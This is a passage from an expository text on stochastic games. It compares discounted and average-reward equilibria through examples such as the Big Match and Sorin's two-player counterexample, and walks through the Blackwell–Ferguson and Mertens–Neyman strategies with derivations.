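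Partner 1's payoffs of 1.5 before the exit and 0.5 after it are possible only because the partners' interests are not fully opposed. Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto proved in *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) that in finite zero-sum games, very patient players who play optimally expect nearly the same payoff at every point of the game. So when p is close to cλ in a zero-sum absorbing game, r and r\* must both tend to the limit value.

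### Other rates of exit

Indifference can also produce exit probabilities much larger than λ. In Renault's zero-sum game, which has value v = 1/(1 + √λ), each player either stays or exits at each stage. Player 1 earns 0 while both stay, 1 forever if exactly one player exits, and 0 forever if both exit at the same stage.

If player 2 exits with probability q, exiting is worth 1 − q to player 1 and staying is worth q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)v. Both must equal v. Substituting v = 1 − q into the second expression gives

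q² = λ(1 − q)²,

so q = √λ/(1 + √λ). Player 1 exits with the same probability, and p is about 2√λ. At λ = 0.0001, play exits after about 51 stages on average, which is very early for players who care about some 10,000 stages.

The next table compares this game with the partnership and with the fishery equilibrium in which overfishing is rare. The last column gives the average reward if the players keep playing the equilibrium for one fixed small λ.

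| Game and player | p for small λ | Limit of α | Limit of discounted payoff | Average reward of limit profile | Average reward of fixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery, either boat | λ²/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partnership, partner 1 | λ | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Renault's game, player 1 | 2√λ | 0 | 1 | 0 | close to 1 |

In the fishery, the limit profile reproduces the discounted payoff but is not an equilibrium. In Renault's game, the fixed equilibrium nearly reproduces the discounted payoff. In the partnership, neither the limit profile nor the fixed equilibrium reproduces it.

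### Puiseux series

The exit probabilities in the table are all close to a constant times a power of λ. A Puiseux series is a power series in a fractional power of λ,

a₀ + a₁ λ^(1/N) + a₂ λ^(2/N) + …,

where N is a positive whole number. In the fishery N is 1, and the overfishing probability is λ + 2λ² + …. In Renault's game N is 2, because the indifference condition is quadratic in q, and the exit probability of each player is √λ − λ + λ^(3/2) − ….

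In *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, Bewley and Kohlberg (1976) showed that the values and optimal strategies of finite zero-sum games have expansions of this kind for small λ. The argument also works for stationary equilibria with any number of players.

1. A stationary profile is an equilibrium at λ if its probabilities are non-negative and add up to one, its payoffs satisfy the discounted payoff equation in each state, and no single action in any state gives a player more. These are finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in λ, the probabilities and the payoffs. Neyman, in *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games*, introduces the method by writing the optimality conditions of a one-shot zero-sum game in the same way.

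2. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, eliminating a variable from such a system leaves another system of the same kind. One can therefore select an equilibrium for each λ so that finitely many polynomial conditions describe each probability and each payoff as a function of λ alone.

3. Any bounded function of this kind has a Puiseux series near λ = 0.

Along such a selection, each probability is either 0 for all small λ or close to aλᵉ, where a is positive and e is a multiple of 1/N. The absorption probability p is a sum of products of these probabilities, so it has the same form. The ratio p/λ tends to 0 if p is 0 or e is above 1, to a if e equals 1, and to infinity if e is below 1. It cannot oscillate, so one of the three limits for α always applies.

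The profiles and payoffs also converge along the selection, so claim A holds for any number of players. *Uniform Equilibrium* uses this step to study three-player games, and *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) uses it to obtain limits of strategies and payoffs.

The choice of equilibrium at each λ matters because a game can have several families of equilibria with different exit rates. One two-by-two game of Vrieze and Thuijsman has a stationary equilibrium in which play never exits, another in which it exits at the first stage, and a third in which one player chooses the exit action with probability √λ/(1 + √λ). A selection that kept switching between these families as λ fell would not converge.

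### Games with many states

In a general stochastic game, the share of discounted time that play spends in each state replaces α. Solan (2017), in *The Modified Stochastic Games*, defines this share for a state s as the expected value of

λ · [1₁ + (1 − λ) 1₂ + (1 − λ)² 1₃ + …],

where 1ₙ is 1 if play is in s at stage n and 0 otherwise. These shares are the weights of the states in the discounted payoff of a stationary profile.

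For a fixed profile, each state's share tends to the long-run proportion of time spent there, but if the profile changes with λ, rare transitions can lead to a different limit. Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto illustrate this with four states. Play leaves state 1 within a few stages and is equally likely to go to each of the others. It moves between states 2 and 3 with probability 5λ^(1/3), from either of them to state 4 with probability λ^(2/3), and from state 4 to state 1 with the same probability, λ^(2/3).

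At λ = 10⁻⁶, play switches between states 2 and 3 about every 20 stages. It takes about 10,000 stages to leave the pair and about as long to leave state 4. The discounted payoff depends mainly on the first million or so stages, so play cycles through these states many times in that period, and the shares of time spent in states 1 to 4 are close to 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 from every starting state. In the limit, the probabilities of leaving states 2, 3 and 4 are all 0, so the single recurrent class that exists at every small positive λ splits into three, and play that starts in state 2 stays there forever. If state 4 pays 1 and the others pay 0, the discounted payoff from state 2 tends to 3/5 as λ tends to 0, but the limit profile earns 0 from that state.

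Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto classify sets of states by how long play takes to leave them. If leaving takes about λ⁻ᴱ stages, the exponent E plays the same role as the power of λ in an absorbing game. Play leaves after a negligible share of discounted time if E is below 1, after a positive share if E equals 1, and too late to matter if E is above 1. Play can return to a set in a general stochastic game, so the share of discounted time spent in each state also depends on where play goes after leaving.

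### Discounted equilibria and the min-max value

In *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games*, Solan calls a profile min-max ε-acceptable if, from every starting state, it gives every player a discounted payoff of at least the min-max value minus ε for all sufficiently small λ. Players may still be able to gain by deviating, so this requirement is weaker than equilibrium.

A stationary discounted equilibrium at one small λ gives every player at least the discounted min-max value at that λ, which is close to the min-max value for patient players. This guarantee may fail at other values of λ because the shares of discounted time change with λ.

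Partner 1's min-max value is 1, because partner 1 can guarantee 1 by working and partner 2 can prevent anything higher by dissolving the firm at once. The equilibrium for λ = 0.01 gives partner 1 exactly 1. If the partners keep using it at λ = 0.001, partner 1's payoff falls to 0.59, and at λ = 0.0001 it is 0.51. The payoff falls because partner 1 gets 1.5 while the firm exists and only 0.5 afterwards, and the weight on the 1.5 drops from one half at λ = 0.01 to about 1 per cent at λ = 0.0001.

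The limit profile can also be unacceptable. In Renault's game, it gives player 1 an average payoff of 0, below player 1's min-max value of 1. Solan uses Sorin's game as an example of both failures.

Solan proves that every finite stochastic game nevertheless has a min-max ε-acceptable profile for every ε > 0, and that the players need little memory to use it. Each strategy can run on an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that selects an action, possibly at random, and then updates its internal state based on the players' actions and the game's next state. It needs no more internal states than the number of game states times the number of players. If the players can coordinate their random choices, they need no memory beyond the game's current state.

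The proof starts from a more complicated strategy profile that Solan and Vieille constructed in 2002, in which actions depend on the whole history. Solan groups states together if the players can move between them at will and each player has the same min-max value in all of them. In some groups, the players can stay and all earn high enough payoffs. In the others, they can leave without lowering anyone's expected min-max value. Play eventually reaches a group of the first kind, and simple automata can replace the history-dependent behaviour in both kinds of group.

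In the partnership, the profile in which partner 1 always works and partner 2 always stays is acceptable, and it earns them 1 and 2 at every λ. Partner 1 could gain by shirking, so this is not an equilibrium without some threat. A stronger version of Solan's theorem adds that no player can gain more than ε from a deviation if the others punish it by holding that player to the min-max value. This does not cover deviations that the others fail to notice, such as a change in how often a player uses actions that the profile already mixes.

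Stationary acceptable profiles exist for a single decision maker and in every absorbing game. Solan leaves open whether they exist in every stochastic game. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) shows that acceptable profiles exist under much more general ways of evaluating a play, with the min-max guarantee holding after every history. They exist even in some games where no strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium after every history.

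## Values carry over in zero-sum games but optimal strategies do not

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives. An equilibrium is a pair of optimal strategies, where player 1's strategy guarantees at least the value of the game and player 2's strategy holds player 1 to at most that value. By Shapley's theorem, such a pair exists for every positive λ. An average-reward game has a value v if, for every ε > 0, player 1 can guarantee at least v − ε and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most v + ε. For a long time, nobody knew whether every finite average-reward game has a value.

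Hugh Everett and Dean Gillette were the first to study undiscounted stochastic games, both in 1957. As Thuijsman recounts, Everett proved that a value exists when all payoffs before absorption are zero, as in Renault's game with value 1/(1 + √λ), and that stationary strategies achieve it up to ε. Gillette introduced an example, later called the Big Match, in which player 2 could hold player 1 to 1/2, but player 1 could guarantee no more than 0 with the strategies then known. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson closed this gap in 1968 with a new kind of strategy for player 1. Elon Kohlberg extended the result to all absorbing games in 1974, and Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman to all finite zero-sum stochastic games in 1981.

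### The Big Match

At each stage, player 2 chooses Left or Right and player 1 tries to guess which. Player 1 earns one point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Player 1 plays Bottom to guess Right, and play then continues. Playing Top to guess Left ends the game, and player 1 receives that stage's payoff at every later stage. Asterisks mark these absorbing payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
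|---|---|---|
| Top | 1\* | 0\* |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

In the robust version of this game, nature had to fix the probability of Right once and for all, but here player 2 can change it at every stage.

Let v be the discounted value. After Bottom, the current point has weight λ and the same game starts again with weight 1 − λ, so Shapley's equation makes v the value of this one-shot game:

| | Left | Right |
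|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | (1 − λ)v | λ + (1 − λ)v |

Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability x. Left then gives player 1 x + (1 − x)(1 − λ)v, and Right gives (1 − x)[λ + (1 − λ)v]. The two are equal when x = λ(1 − x), or

x = λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose player 2 plays Left with probability y. Top is worth y to player 1, and Bottom is worth λ(1 − y) + (1 − λ)v. Both must equal v, so y = v and v = λ(1 − v) + (1 − λ)v, which gives v = y = 1/2 at every λ.

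Player 2's optimal strategy is a coin toss. It gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2 at every stage whatever player 1 does, so it is also optimal for the average reward. The difficulty is only with player 1, whose probability of playing Top tends to 0 as λ does.

The α formula for rare exits shows why this probability is optimal. If both players use stationary strategies, player 1 earns 1 − y per stage before the exit and y afterwards, so the discounted payoff is α(1 − y) + (1 − α)y. At x = λ/(1 + λ), the weight α is exactly 1/2, and the payoff is 1/2 for every y, because playing Left more often lowers the payoff before the exit by as much as it raises the payoff afterwards.

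### No stationary strategy guarantees anything

This balance holds at only one discount rate. If player 1 uses the strategy for λ = 0.01 while the true rate is λ′, then α = λ′/(0.01 + λ′). Player 2 can choose y = 0 or y = 1, so player 1 is guaranteed only the smaller of α and 1 − α.

| True discount rate | α | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | Always Left | 0.091 |
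| 0.01 | 0.5 | Any | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | Always Right | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | Always Right | 0.010 |

As in the robust version, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0 under average reward. If player 1 plays Top with a fixed positive probability, player 2 can hold the payoff to 0 by always playing Right, because player 1 is certain to play Top eventually. Player 2 can also hold the payoff to 0 against the limit strategy, in which player 1 never plays Top, by always playing Left.

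Claims C and D both fail, but differently than in the partnership, where the average reward of the limit profile differed from the limit of the discounted payoffs. Here, player 1 averages 1/2 both in the limit profile and when the players keep using the equilibrium for one small λ. But under average reward, player 2 can gain by deviating from either profile, and player 2's best reply reduces player 1's average from 1/2 to 0.

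The failure does not depend on the exact payoffs. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) solves a version in which the payoff for Bottom against Right is a number a between 0 and 1, instead of 1. The discounted value is a/(1 + a) for every λ, and player 1's exit probability is λa/(1 + λa). The same two replies limit every stationary strategy to an average payoff of 0.

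### Knowing the stage number does not help

Player 1 could instead let the probability of Top depend on the stage number. Such a strategy, which depends only on the current state and stage, is called a Markov strategy. Markov strategies work if player 1 knows when the game will end. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* (2018) notes that playing Top with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain is optimal. This probability equals the one for the discounted game with λ = 1/k.

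If the game has no known end, no Markov strategy guarantees player 1 a positive average reward. Consider any such strategy and any small ε > 0. The probabilities that player 1 first plays Top at each stage add up to at most one, so after some stage N the remaining probabilities add up to less than ε. Suppose player 2 plays Right through stage N and Left from then on. If player 1 plays Top by stage N, the payoff is 0 forever. If player 1 never plays Top, the payoff is 0 at every stage after N. Player 1 gets a positive average reward only by first playing Top after stage N, which happens with probability less than ε, so the expected average reward is below ε.

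Remembering player 2's actions can help player 1, even though the game ahead is the same at every stage until player 1 plays Top, and past points cannot be changed. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* warns against concluding from these facts that such memory is useless. A player 1 who reacts to past actions changes what player 2 can achieve with a given sequence of actions. The reply above works because player 2 can play Right until player 1 has almost no chance left of ever playing Top. Player 1 wins a point per stage during that time, and a strategy that uses this information can respond when player 2 switches to Left.

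### The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy

Renault proves Blackwell and Ferguson's result with the following strategy. Player 1 keeps a counter k, which starts at a positive whole number M. It goes up by one whenever player 2 plays Right and down by one whenever player 2 plays Left. At each stage, player 1 plays Top with probability

1/(k + 1)².

When player 2 has mostly played Right, player 1 has collected many points and rarely risks Top. When player 2 has mostly played Left, player 1 has collected few points but plays Top more often, and Top wins against Left. At k = 0, player 1 always plays Top, so the counter never becomes negative.

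The proof has two parts. The first ignores the points won before the exit and credits player 1 with 1/2 for each of those stages instead. After the exit, player 1 receives 1 or 0 as usual. Let

u(k) = k/(2(k + 1)),

which is always slightly below 1/2. Suppose that player 1 can expect at least u(k − 1) or u(k + 1) once the counter has moved. If player 2 plays Left when k is positive, player 1 can expect at least

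1/(k + 1)² + [1 − 1/(k + 1)²] · u(k − 1) = u(k).

If player 2 plays Right, player 1 can expect at least

[1 − 1/(k + 1)²] · u(k + 1) = u(k).

The two results are equal, so player 2's choice of action cannot lower the guarantee. At k = 0 the guarantee is 0, and no outcome can give less. By induction over the stages, the expected credit at every stage is at least u(M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

The second part compares the credit with the points that player 1 really wins before the exit. Because the counter never drops below 0, player 2 has played Left at most M times more than Right. Player 1's points therefore fall short of half a point per stage by at most M/2 in total. Over T stages, the expected average payoff is at least

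M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

With M = 49, this bound is 0.49 − 24.5/T, which is at least 0.48 from stage 2,450 onwards. If play never exits, the lower limit of player 1's running average is at least 1/2, so the strategy also guarantees an average reward of 0.49. A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2, but the strategy takes longer to reach it.

Player 1 now does well against the replies that defeated the simpler strategies. If player 2 always plays Right, the probability of Top shrinks so quickly that the chance of player 1 ever playing it is only 1/(M + 1), or 2 per cent, and the average reward is 0.98. If player 2 always plays Left, player 1 plays Top within 50 stages and earns 1 forever. If player 2 plays Right for a million stages and then Left, player 1 reaches the switch without having played Top with probability at least 98 per cent, and is then certain to end up earning 1 forever.

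When the counter k is positive, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/(k + 1)², which is optimal in the discounted game with λ = 1/(k(k + 2)), or about 0.0004 when k = 49. Player 1 is therefore playing optimally for a discount rate that depends on the history. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, describes strategies of this type in the same way.

### How much player 1 must remember

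The counter can take about 2n different values in the first n stages. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* surveys results on reducing this number. With high probability, a strategy from 2016 uses a number of values that grows only like a power of log n. A strategy with a fixed, finite number of memory states needs both the stage number and a randomized rule for updating its memory to guarantee anything.

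The paper shows that two memory states are enough if player 1 knows the stage number and updates the memory at random. Player 1 divides time into blocks whose length grows very slowly. Each block starts in an alert state, in which player 1 plays Top with a probability that rises during the block. Each time player 2 plays Right, player 1 leaves the alert state with a small fixed probability and then plays Bottom until the block ends. This random sampling of player 2's actions replaces the exact count.

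Against an opponent who must use a stationary strategy, player 1 can still guarantee an average of 1/2 with the policy from the robust version, which tosses a coin once to decide whether to play Top at the first stage or never. This is special to the Big Match. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) constructs a variant in which, even against a stationary opponent, no Markov strategy is nearly optimal for all small λ, but a simple strategy that uses the history is.

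### Why discounted values converge

Claim A holds for the Big Match because the game's value does not depend on λ. For finite zero-sum games in general, claim A follows from Bewley and Kohlberg's 1976 theorem that the value v_λ(s) from each state s has a Puiseux series for small λ. The value therefore converges as λ tends to 0. The values of the n-stage games converge to the same limit as n grows.

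The proof applies the elimination argument behind Puiseux series to Shapley's equation. A vector w is the vector of values at λ if there are probabilities x(a) and y(b) in each state s that satisfy two sets of inequalities:

- for every action b of player 2, Σ x(a) [λ r(s, a, b) + (1 − λ) Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′)] ≥ w(s);
- for every action a of player 1, Σ y(b) [λ r(s, a, b) + (1 − λ) Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′)] ≤ w(s).

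The first set means that x guarantees player 1 at least w, and the second means that y keeps player 1 from getting more than w. Eliminating x and y leaves polynomial conditions on only λ and w. Shapley's equation has exactly one solution at each λ, so these conditions determine the Puiseux series of w without selecting among several equilibria.

Renault (2021), in *Limit value in stochastic games*, presents a more direct formula that Luc Attia and Miquel Oliu-Barton found in 2019. It uses a matrix with a row for each of player 1's pure stationary strategies and a column for each of player 2's. For each pair of strategies, P is the transition matrix, D is the determinant of I − (1 − λ)P, and g is the discounted payoff from the starting state. The value of the game is the only number z for which the matrix with entries D(g − z) has value zero. The formula works because g is a ratio with denominator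 D, and multiplying by D turns the problem into an ordinary matrix game.

In an absorbing game where each pair of actions either exits for certain or stays for certain, D is proportional to 1 for an exit and to λ for staying. For the Big Match, the matrix is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 − z | −z |
| Bottom | −λz | λ(1 − z) |

When both players have to mix, a two-by-two matrix has value zero exactly when its determinant is zero. Here that means λ(1 − z)² = λz², and λ cancels, so z = 1/2 at every discount rate. In Renault's game, only one pair of actions keeps play in the same state, and the condition becomes λz² = (1 − z)². Its solution, z = 1/(1 + √λ), depends on λ.

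The result for finite horizons follows from comparing the n-stage value vₙ with the discounted value wₙ at λ = 1/n. Both come from solving a one-shot game in each state, and the value of a one-shot game never changes by more than its largest entry does. If dₙ is the largest difference between vₙ and wₙ over the states, this gives

(n + 1)dₙ₊₁ ≤ n dₙ + n · |wₙ₊₁ − wₙ|,

where the last term uses the largest change over the states. By the Puiseux series, the changes |wₙ₊₁ − wₙ| have a finite sum. Adding up the inequalities then shows that dₙ tends to 0. The n-stage values can behave less regularly than the discounted ones: Bewley and Kohlberg gave an example in which vₙ is close to (log n)/n for large n, which no series in fractional powers of n can reproduce.

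The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions. Values can fail to converge when a player has infinitely many actions, and *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs* describes positive results for games with infinitely many states as scarce.

### The Mertens–Neyman strategy

Mertens and Neyman (1981) proved in *Stochastic Games* that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value in average reward. The players can achieve the limit of the discounted values to within any ε > 0, which does not follow from convergence of the values alone.

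Their strategy generalises the counter of the Big Match. In Renault's version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and player 1 keeps a score that determines a current discount rate λ. The higher the score, the smaller λ is. Each stage has three steps:

1. Player 1 plays an optimal action for the discounted game with the current λ.
2. Player 1 observes the payoff g and the next state s′, and adds g − v_λ(s′) + 4ε to the score. If this would take the score below its starting level, player 1 resets it to that level.
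3. The new score determines the λ for the next stage.

Player 1 becomes more patient when he has been earning more than the value and less patient when he has been earning less. In the Big Match, the score rises after each Right and falls after each Left by about 1/2, so each change is about half the corresponding change in the Blackwell–Ferguson counter.

The guarantee starts from Shapley's equation. Whatever player 2 does in state s, an optimal action for λ ensures that the expected value of λg + (1 − λ)v_λ(s′) is at least v_λ(s). Rearranged, this means

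E[v_λ(s′)] − v_λ(s) ≥ λ · E[v_λ(s′) − g].

If player 1's payoff falls short of the value of the next state by one unit on average, the expected value of the state must rise by at least λ. Player 2 can therefore lower current payoffs only by moving play to states that are better for player 1. Low payoffs also raise λ, so the longer player 2 keeps payoffs low, the more the expected value of the state must rise for each unit of shortfall.

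High payoffs have the opposite effect, since each unit that player 1 earns above the value may lower the value of the state by λ. Player 2 still gains little by giving player 1 high payoffs for a long time, because Mertens and Neyman make λ shrink fast enough as the score rises that all such losses total less than ε. In the Big Match, λ is about 1/k², and the sum of 1/k² over all k above M is about 1/M, so player 1 loses little when the counter starts at a large M.

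Changing λ also changes v_λ, the function player 1 uses to measure success. The proof needs Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem here because the Puiseux series limits how quickly v_λ can change, and if λ depends on the score in a suitable way, v_λ changes by at most ελ at each stage.

The extra 4ε in the score keeps the score from staying at its starting level. This term makes the expected value of the state, after a small correction, grow by at least 2ελ per stage. Values cannot exceed 1, so the expected sum of all the λ's is at most 1/ε. If λ₁ is the starting rate, the score can therefore be at its lowest level for only about 1/(ελ₁) stages on average, a negligible share of a long game.

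At all other stages, the rule for the score gives

g = v_λ(s′) − 4ε + (change in score).

The score never ends below where it started, so its changes over a long game add up to at least zero. The average payoff is therefore at least the average value of the states visited, minus 4ε and terms that vanish as the game gets longer. The expected value of the current state stays close to the limit value v. With Renault's constants, the resulting lower bound is v − 8ε for every sufficiently long horizon and every strategy of player 2.

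Player 2 can use the same method with the roles reversed. The two strategies form a uniform ε-equilibrium once the error terms are small enough.

Claims A and B therefore hold in every finite zero-sum game, although B holds for ε-equilibria and not always for exact ones. The discounted values converge to the average-reward value, but in the Big Match player 1 can only come within ε of it. The result also depends on how one averages, since Neyman constructs time-invariant ways of weighting stages under which player 1 can guarantee nothing in the Big Match. Claims C and D fail in general because the strategies that achieve the limit need not be stationary.

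### Games with perfect information

A zero-sum stochastic game has perfect information if, in each state, only one of the players has more than one action. Chess-like games have this form, with the position and the player to move as the state. Liggett and Lippman (1969) proved in *Stochastic Games with Perfect Information and Time Average Payoff* that both players in such a game have pure stationary strategies that are optimal for the average reward.

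Blackwell's argument for a single decision maker explains why. In Shapley's equation, "val" becomes a maximum in player 1's states and a minimum in player 2's, so at every λ there is an optimal pair of pure stationary strategies. There are finitely many such pairs, so the same comparison of rational functions gives a positive threshold below which any pair (f, g) that is optimal at one λ is optimal at every smaller λ.

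In the limit, f still earns at least v against every pure stationary strategy of player 2, and g still limits player 1 to at most v under every pure stationary strategy. Strategies with memory do no better than pure stationary ones against a fixed stationary strategy, so f and g are optimal against all strategies.

All four claims hold here without any ε, and ties between actions cause no problems, just as with a single decision maker. The value is also a rational function of λ near 0, so the square root in Renault's game cannot occur here.

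Both players in the Big Match need to randomise because they move simultaneously. If player 1 could see player 2's choice before guessing, player 1 would play Top against Left and Bottom against Right, and would earn 1 at every stage. If player 2 could see the guess first, player 2 would always make it wrong, and player 1 would earn 0. With simultaneous moves, player 1 has to play Top in the discounted game with a probability that shrinks with λ.

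*On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) uses these ideas in an algorithm that searches for an optimal pair of strategies. The algorithm starts with any pure stationary strategy for player 2, finds a Blackwell-optimal reply for player 1, then finds a Blackwell-optimal reply for player 2 to that strategy, and continues alternating. If it reaches a pair in which each strategy is a Blackwell-optimal reply to the other, that pair is optimal for the average reward.

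In games that are not zero-sum, perfect information does not guarantee a stationary average-reward ε-equilibrium. Thuijsman gives a two-player example with four states, two of them absorbing, in which each player has a choice in only one state. If player 2 plays a certain action with positive probability, player 2 would do better to drop it, given player 1's best stationary reply. Once player 2 drops it, player 1's best reply changes, and player 2 would do better to use the action again. For small ε, the game has no stationary average-reward ε-equilibrium, although it has an equilibrium with threats.

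## A two-player game whose discounted and average equilibrium payoffs are disjoint

Claim B holds in the fishery, the partnership and every finite zero-sum game, even where claims C and D fail, but it does not hold in every finite stochastic game. Sorin gave a counterexample in 1986 with two players, two actions each and a single non-absorbing state. It disproved the natural conjecture that claim B always holds for at least some limit of discounted equilibrium payoffs. A proof of that conjecture would also have shown that every finite stochastic game has an average-reward equilibrium payoff.

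### Sorin's game

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0)\* | (0, 2)\* |
| Bottom | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Player 1 chooses the row and receives the first payoff in each pair. As in the Big Match, Top fixes that stage's payoffs forever and Bottom continues the game. Player 1 therefore decides when the payoffs become fixed, but player 2's action at that stage determines who benefits.

Player 1's payoffs are those of the Big Match, so player 1's min-max value is 1/2, which player 2 can enforce by tossing a coin at every stage.

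Player 2's min-max value is 2/3. If player 2 plays Left with probability y at every stage, player 2 expects y per stage before the exit and 2(1 − y) afterwards. Both equal 2/3 when y = 2/3, so player 2 can guarantee that amount. To see that player 1 can prevent player 2 from getting more, let α be the weight of the stages before the exit in the discounted payoff. Player 2 then receives

αy + (1 − α) · 2(1 − y),

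which equals 2/3 for every y if α = 2/3. By the formula for α, player 1 achieves this by playing Top with probability λ/(λ + 2). Player 2's discounted min-max value is therefore 2/3 at every λ, and by the Mertens–Neyman theorem it is also 2/3 for the average reward.

Sorin calls (1/2, 2/3) the threat point, because player 2 can hold player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 and player 1 can hold player 2 to 2/3. The feasible payoffs form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Many of them, such as (0.6, 0.8), are better for both players than the threat point.

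### The discounted game has one equilibrium payoff

Sorin's first theorem is that, for every λ, the only discounted equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 2/3), even when the players' strategies can depend on the whole history.

The proof uses the fact that Bottom leads back to the same game. If an equilibrium reaches a given history with positive probability, play from there on is also an equilibrium of the original game, so it cannot give either player more than their highest equilibrium payoff.

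Let w be player 2's highest equilibrium payoff, and consider an equilibrium that achieves it. Let s and t be the probabilities of Top and Left at the first stage.

1. Both players must randomise at the first stage. If player 1 played Top for certain, player 2 would play Right and player 1 would earn 0, although player 1 can guarantee 1/2. If player 2 played Left for certain, player 1 would play Top for certain, which is impossible. If player 1 played Bottom for certain, player 2 would still play Right with positive probability, and Right would earn 0 now and at most w from the next stage on. Its value would be at most (1 − λ)w, which is less than w. Finally, if player 2 played Right for certain, player 1 would play Bottom for certain, which is also impossible.

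2. Player 2 must be indifferent between Left and Right. Let w′ and w″ be player 2's payoffs from the next stage on after Bottom and Left and after Bottom and Right. Then

   w = (1 − s)[λ + (1 − λ)w′] = 2s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)w″.

   Neither w′ nor w″ exceeds w. Replacing both by w gives two inequalities:

   w ≤ (1 − s)[λ + (1 − λ)w],
   (1 − s)[2 − (1 − λ)w] ≤ 2 − w.

   Eliminating s gives

   w[2 − (1 − λ)w] ≤ (2 − w)[λ + (1 − λ)w],

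   which simplifies to 3λw ≤ 2λ, or w ≤ 2/3. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3, so every equilibrium gives player 2 exactly that.

3. Now let u be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff, and consider an equilibrium that achieves it. Both players must again randomise at the first stage, because if player 1 played Bottom for certain, Right would earn player 2 only (1 − λ) · 2/3. Top is worth t to player 1, so u = t. Bottom is worth at most λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)u. Since player 1 is indifferent,

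   u ≤ λ(1 − u) + (1 − λ)u,

   which gives u ≤ 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee 1/2, so every equilibrium gives player 1 exactly that.

With these payoffs, the indifference conditions give s = λ/(λ + 2) and t = 1/2. Every sequence of actions without Top has positive probability, so the same argument applies at each later stage until play exits. Unlike the fishery, the game therefore has only one discounted equilibrium for each λ, and it is stationary.

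In this equilibrium, the players average (1/2, 1/2) per stage before the exit and (1/2, 1) afterwards. The weight α is exactly 2/3 at every λ, so the discounted payoff is

2/3 · (1/2, 1/2) + 1/3 · (1/2, 1) = (1/2, 2/3).

Each player's equilibrium strategy holds the other player to their min-max value but does not guarantee the player's own. Player 2's coin toss guarantees only 1/2, but player 2 could guarantee 2/3 by playing Left with probability 2/3. Player 1's strategy guarantees only 1/3, because player 2 could always play Left. Player 1 could guarantee 1/2 by playing Top with probability λ/(1 + λ).

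Sorin notes that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had already observed this phenomenon. If both players used their safe strategies instead, they would again receive (1/2, 2/3), but each could gain by deviating. Player 1 could receive 2/3 by playing Top at once, and player 2 could receive 1 by always playing Right.

### The average-reward equilibrium payoffs

An average-reward equilibrium payoff here means a limit of ε-equilibrium payoffs as ε tends to 0. Sorin's second theorem is that these payoffs are exactly the pairs

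(a, 2(1 − a)) with 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 2/3.

They form the segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), which contains every feasible payoff that gives both players at least their min-max values and cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other.

#### Why there are no others

Consider an average-reward ε-equilibrium in which, with probability q, play never exits. If play has not exited by some late stage N, it almost certainly never will. From then on, the players' payoffs add up to about 1 per stage, because Bottom gives a total of 1 whatever player 2 does.

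But either player could switch at stage N to a strategy that guarantees nearly their min-max value, and the two min-max values add up to 7/6. The two players' possible gains therefore total about 1/6, so at least one player could gain about 1/12 whenever play reaches stage N without an exit. Play does so with probability at least q, and neither player can gain more than ε overall, so q is at most 12ε.

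As ε tends to 0, the probability of an exit tends to 1, and the payoffs approach the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 2), whose points have the form (a, 2(1 − a)). Player 1 must receive at least 1/2 and player 2 at least 2/3, so a lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

#### How the players achieve each point

For any a in this range, Player 2 plays Left with probability a at every stage, regardless of the history. Player 1 uses a version of the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, with a counter k that starts at a large number M, goes up by a after each Right and goes down by 1 − a after each Left. Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/k², and for certain once k is 1 or less.

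Player 1 cannot gain by deviating. Against player 2's strategy, player 1 expects 1 − a per stage before the exit and a per stage afterwards. Because a is at least 1/2, no strategy can earn more than a. The counter moves up and down by equal amounts on average, so it eventually falls to 1 or below unless player 1 plays Top earlier. The exit is therefore certain, and player 1's average reward is a.

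Player 2 might try to play Right more often when an exit is likely. To bound the effect of this, let an exit against Left score 1 − a, an exit against Right score −a, and no exit score 0. Whatever player 2 does, the expected score starting from counter k is at least −1/k over any number of stages.

The proof is by induction on the number of stages left. When k is above 1, the bound for the next counter value implies that the expected score after Left is at least

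(1 − a)/k² − (1 − 1/k²)/(k − 1 + a) = −1/k + [1 − (1 − a)²]/[k²(k − 1 + a)],

and after Right it is at least

−a/k² − (1 − 1/k²)/(k + a) = −1/k + (1 − a²)/[k²(k + a)].

Both are above −1/k. When k is 1 or less, player 1 exits at once, so the score is at least −a, which is also above −1/k.

Now let L and R be the probabilities that play has exited against Left and against Right by some stage. The bound says that (1 − a)L − aR ≥ −1/M, or equivalently

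2R ≤ 2(1 − a)(L + R) + 2/M.

The left side is player 2's expected payoff from exits, so player 2 can average at most slightly more than 2(1 − a) from them.

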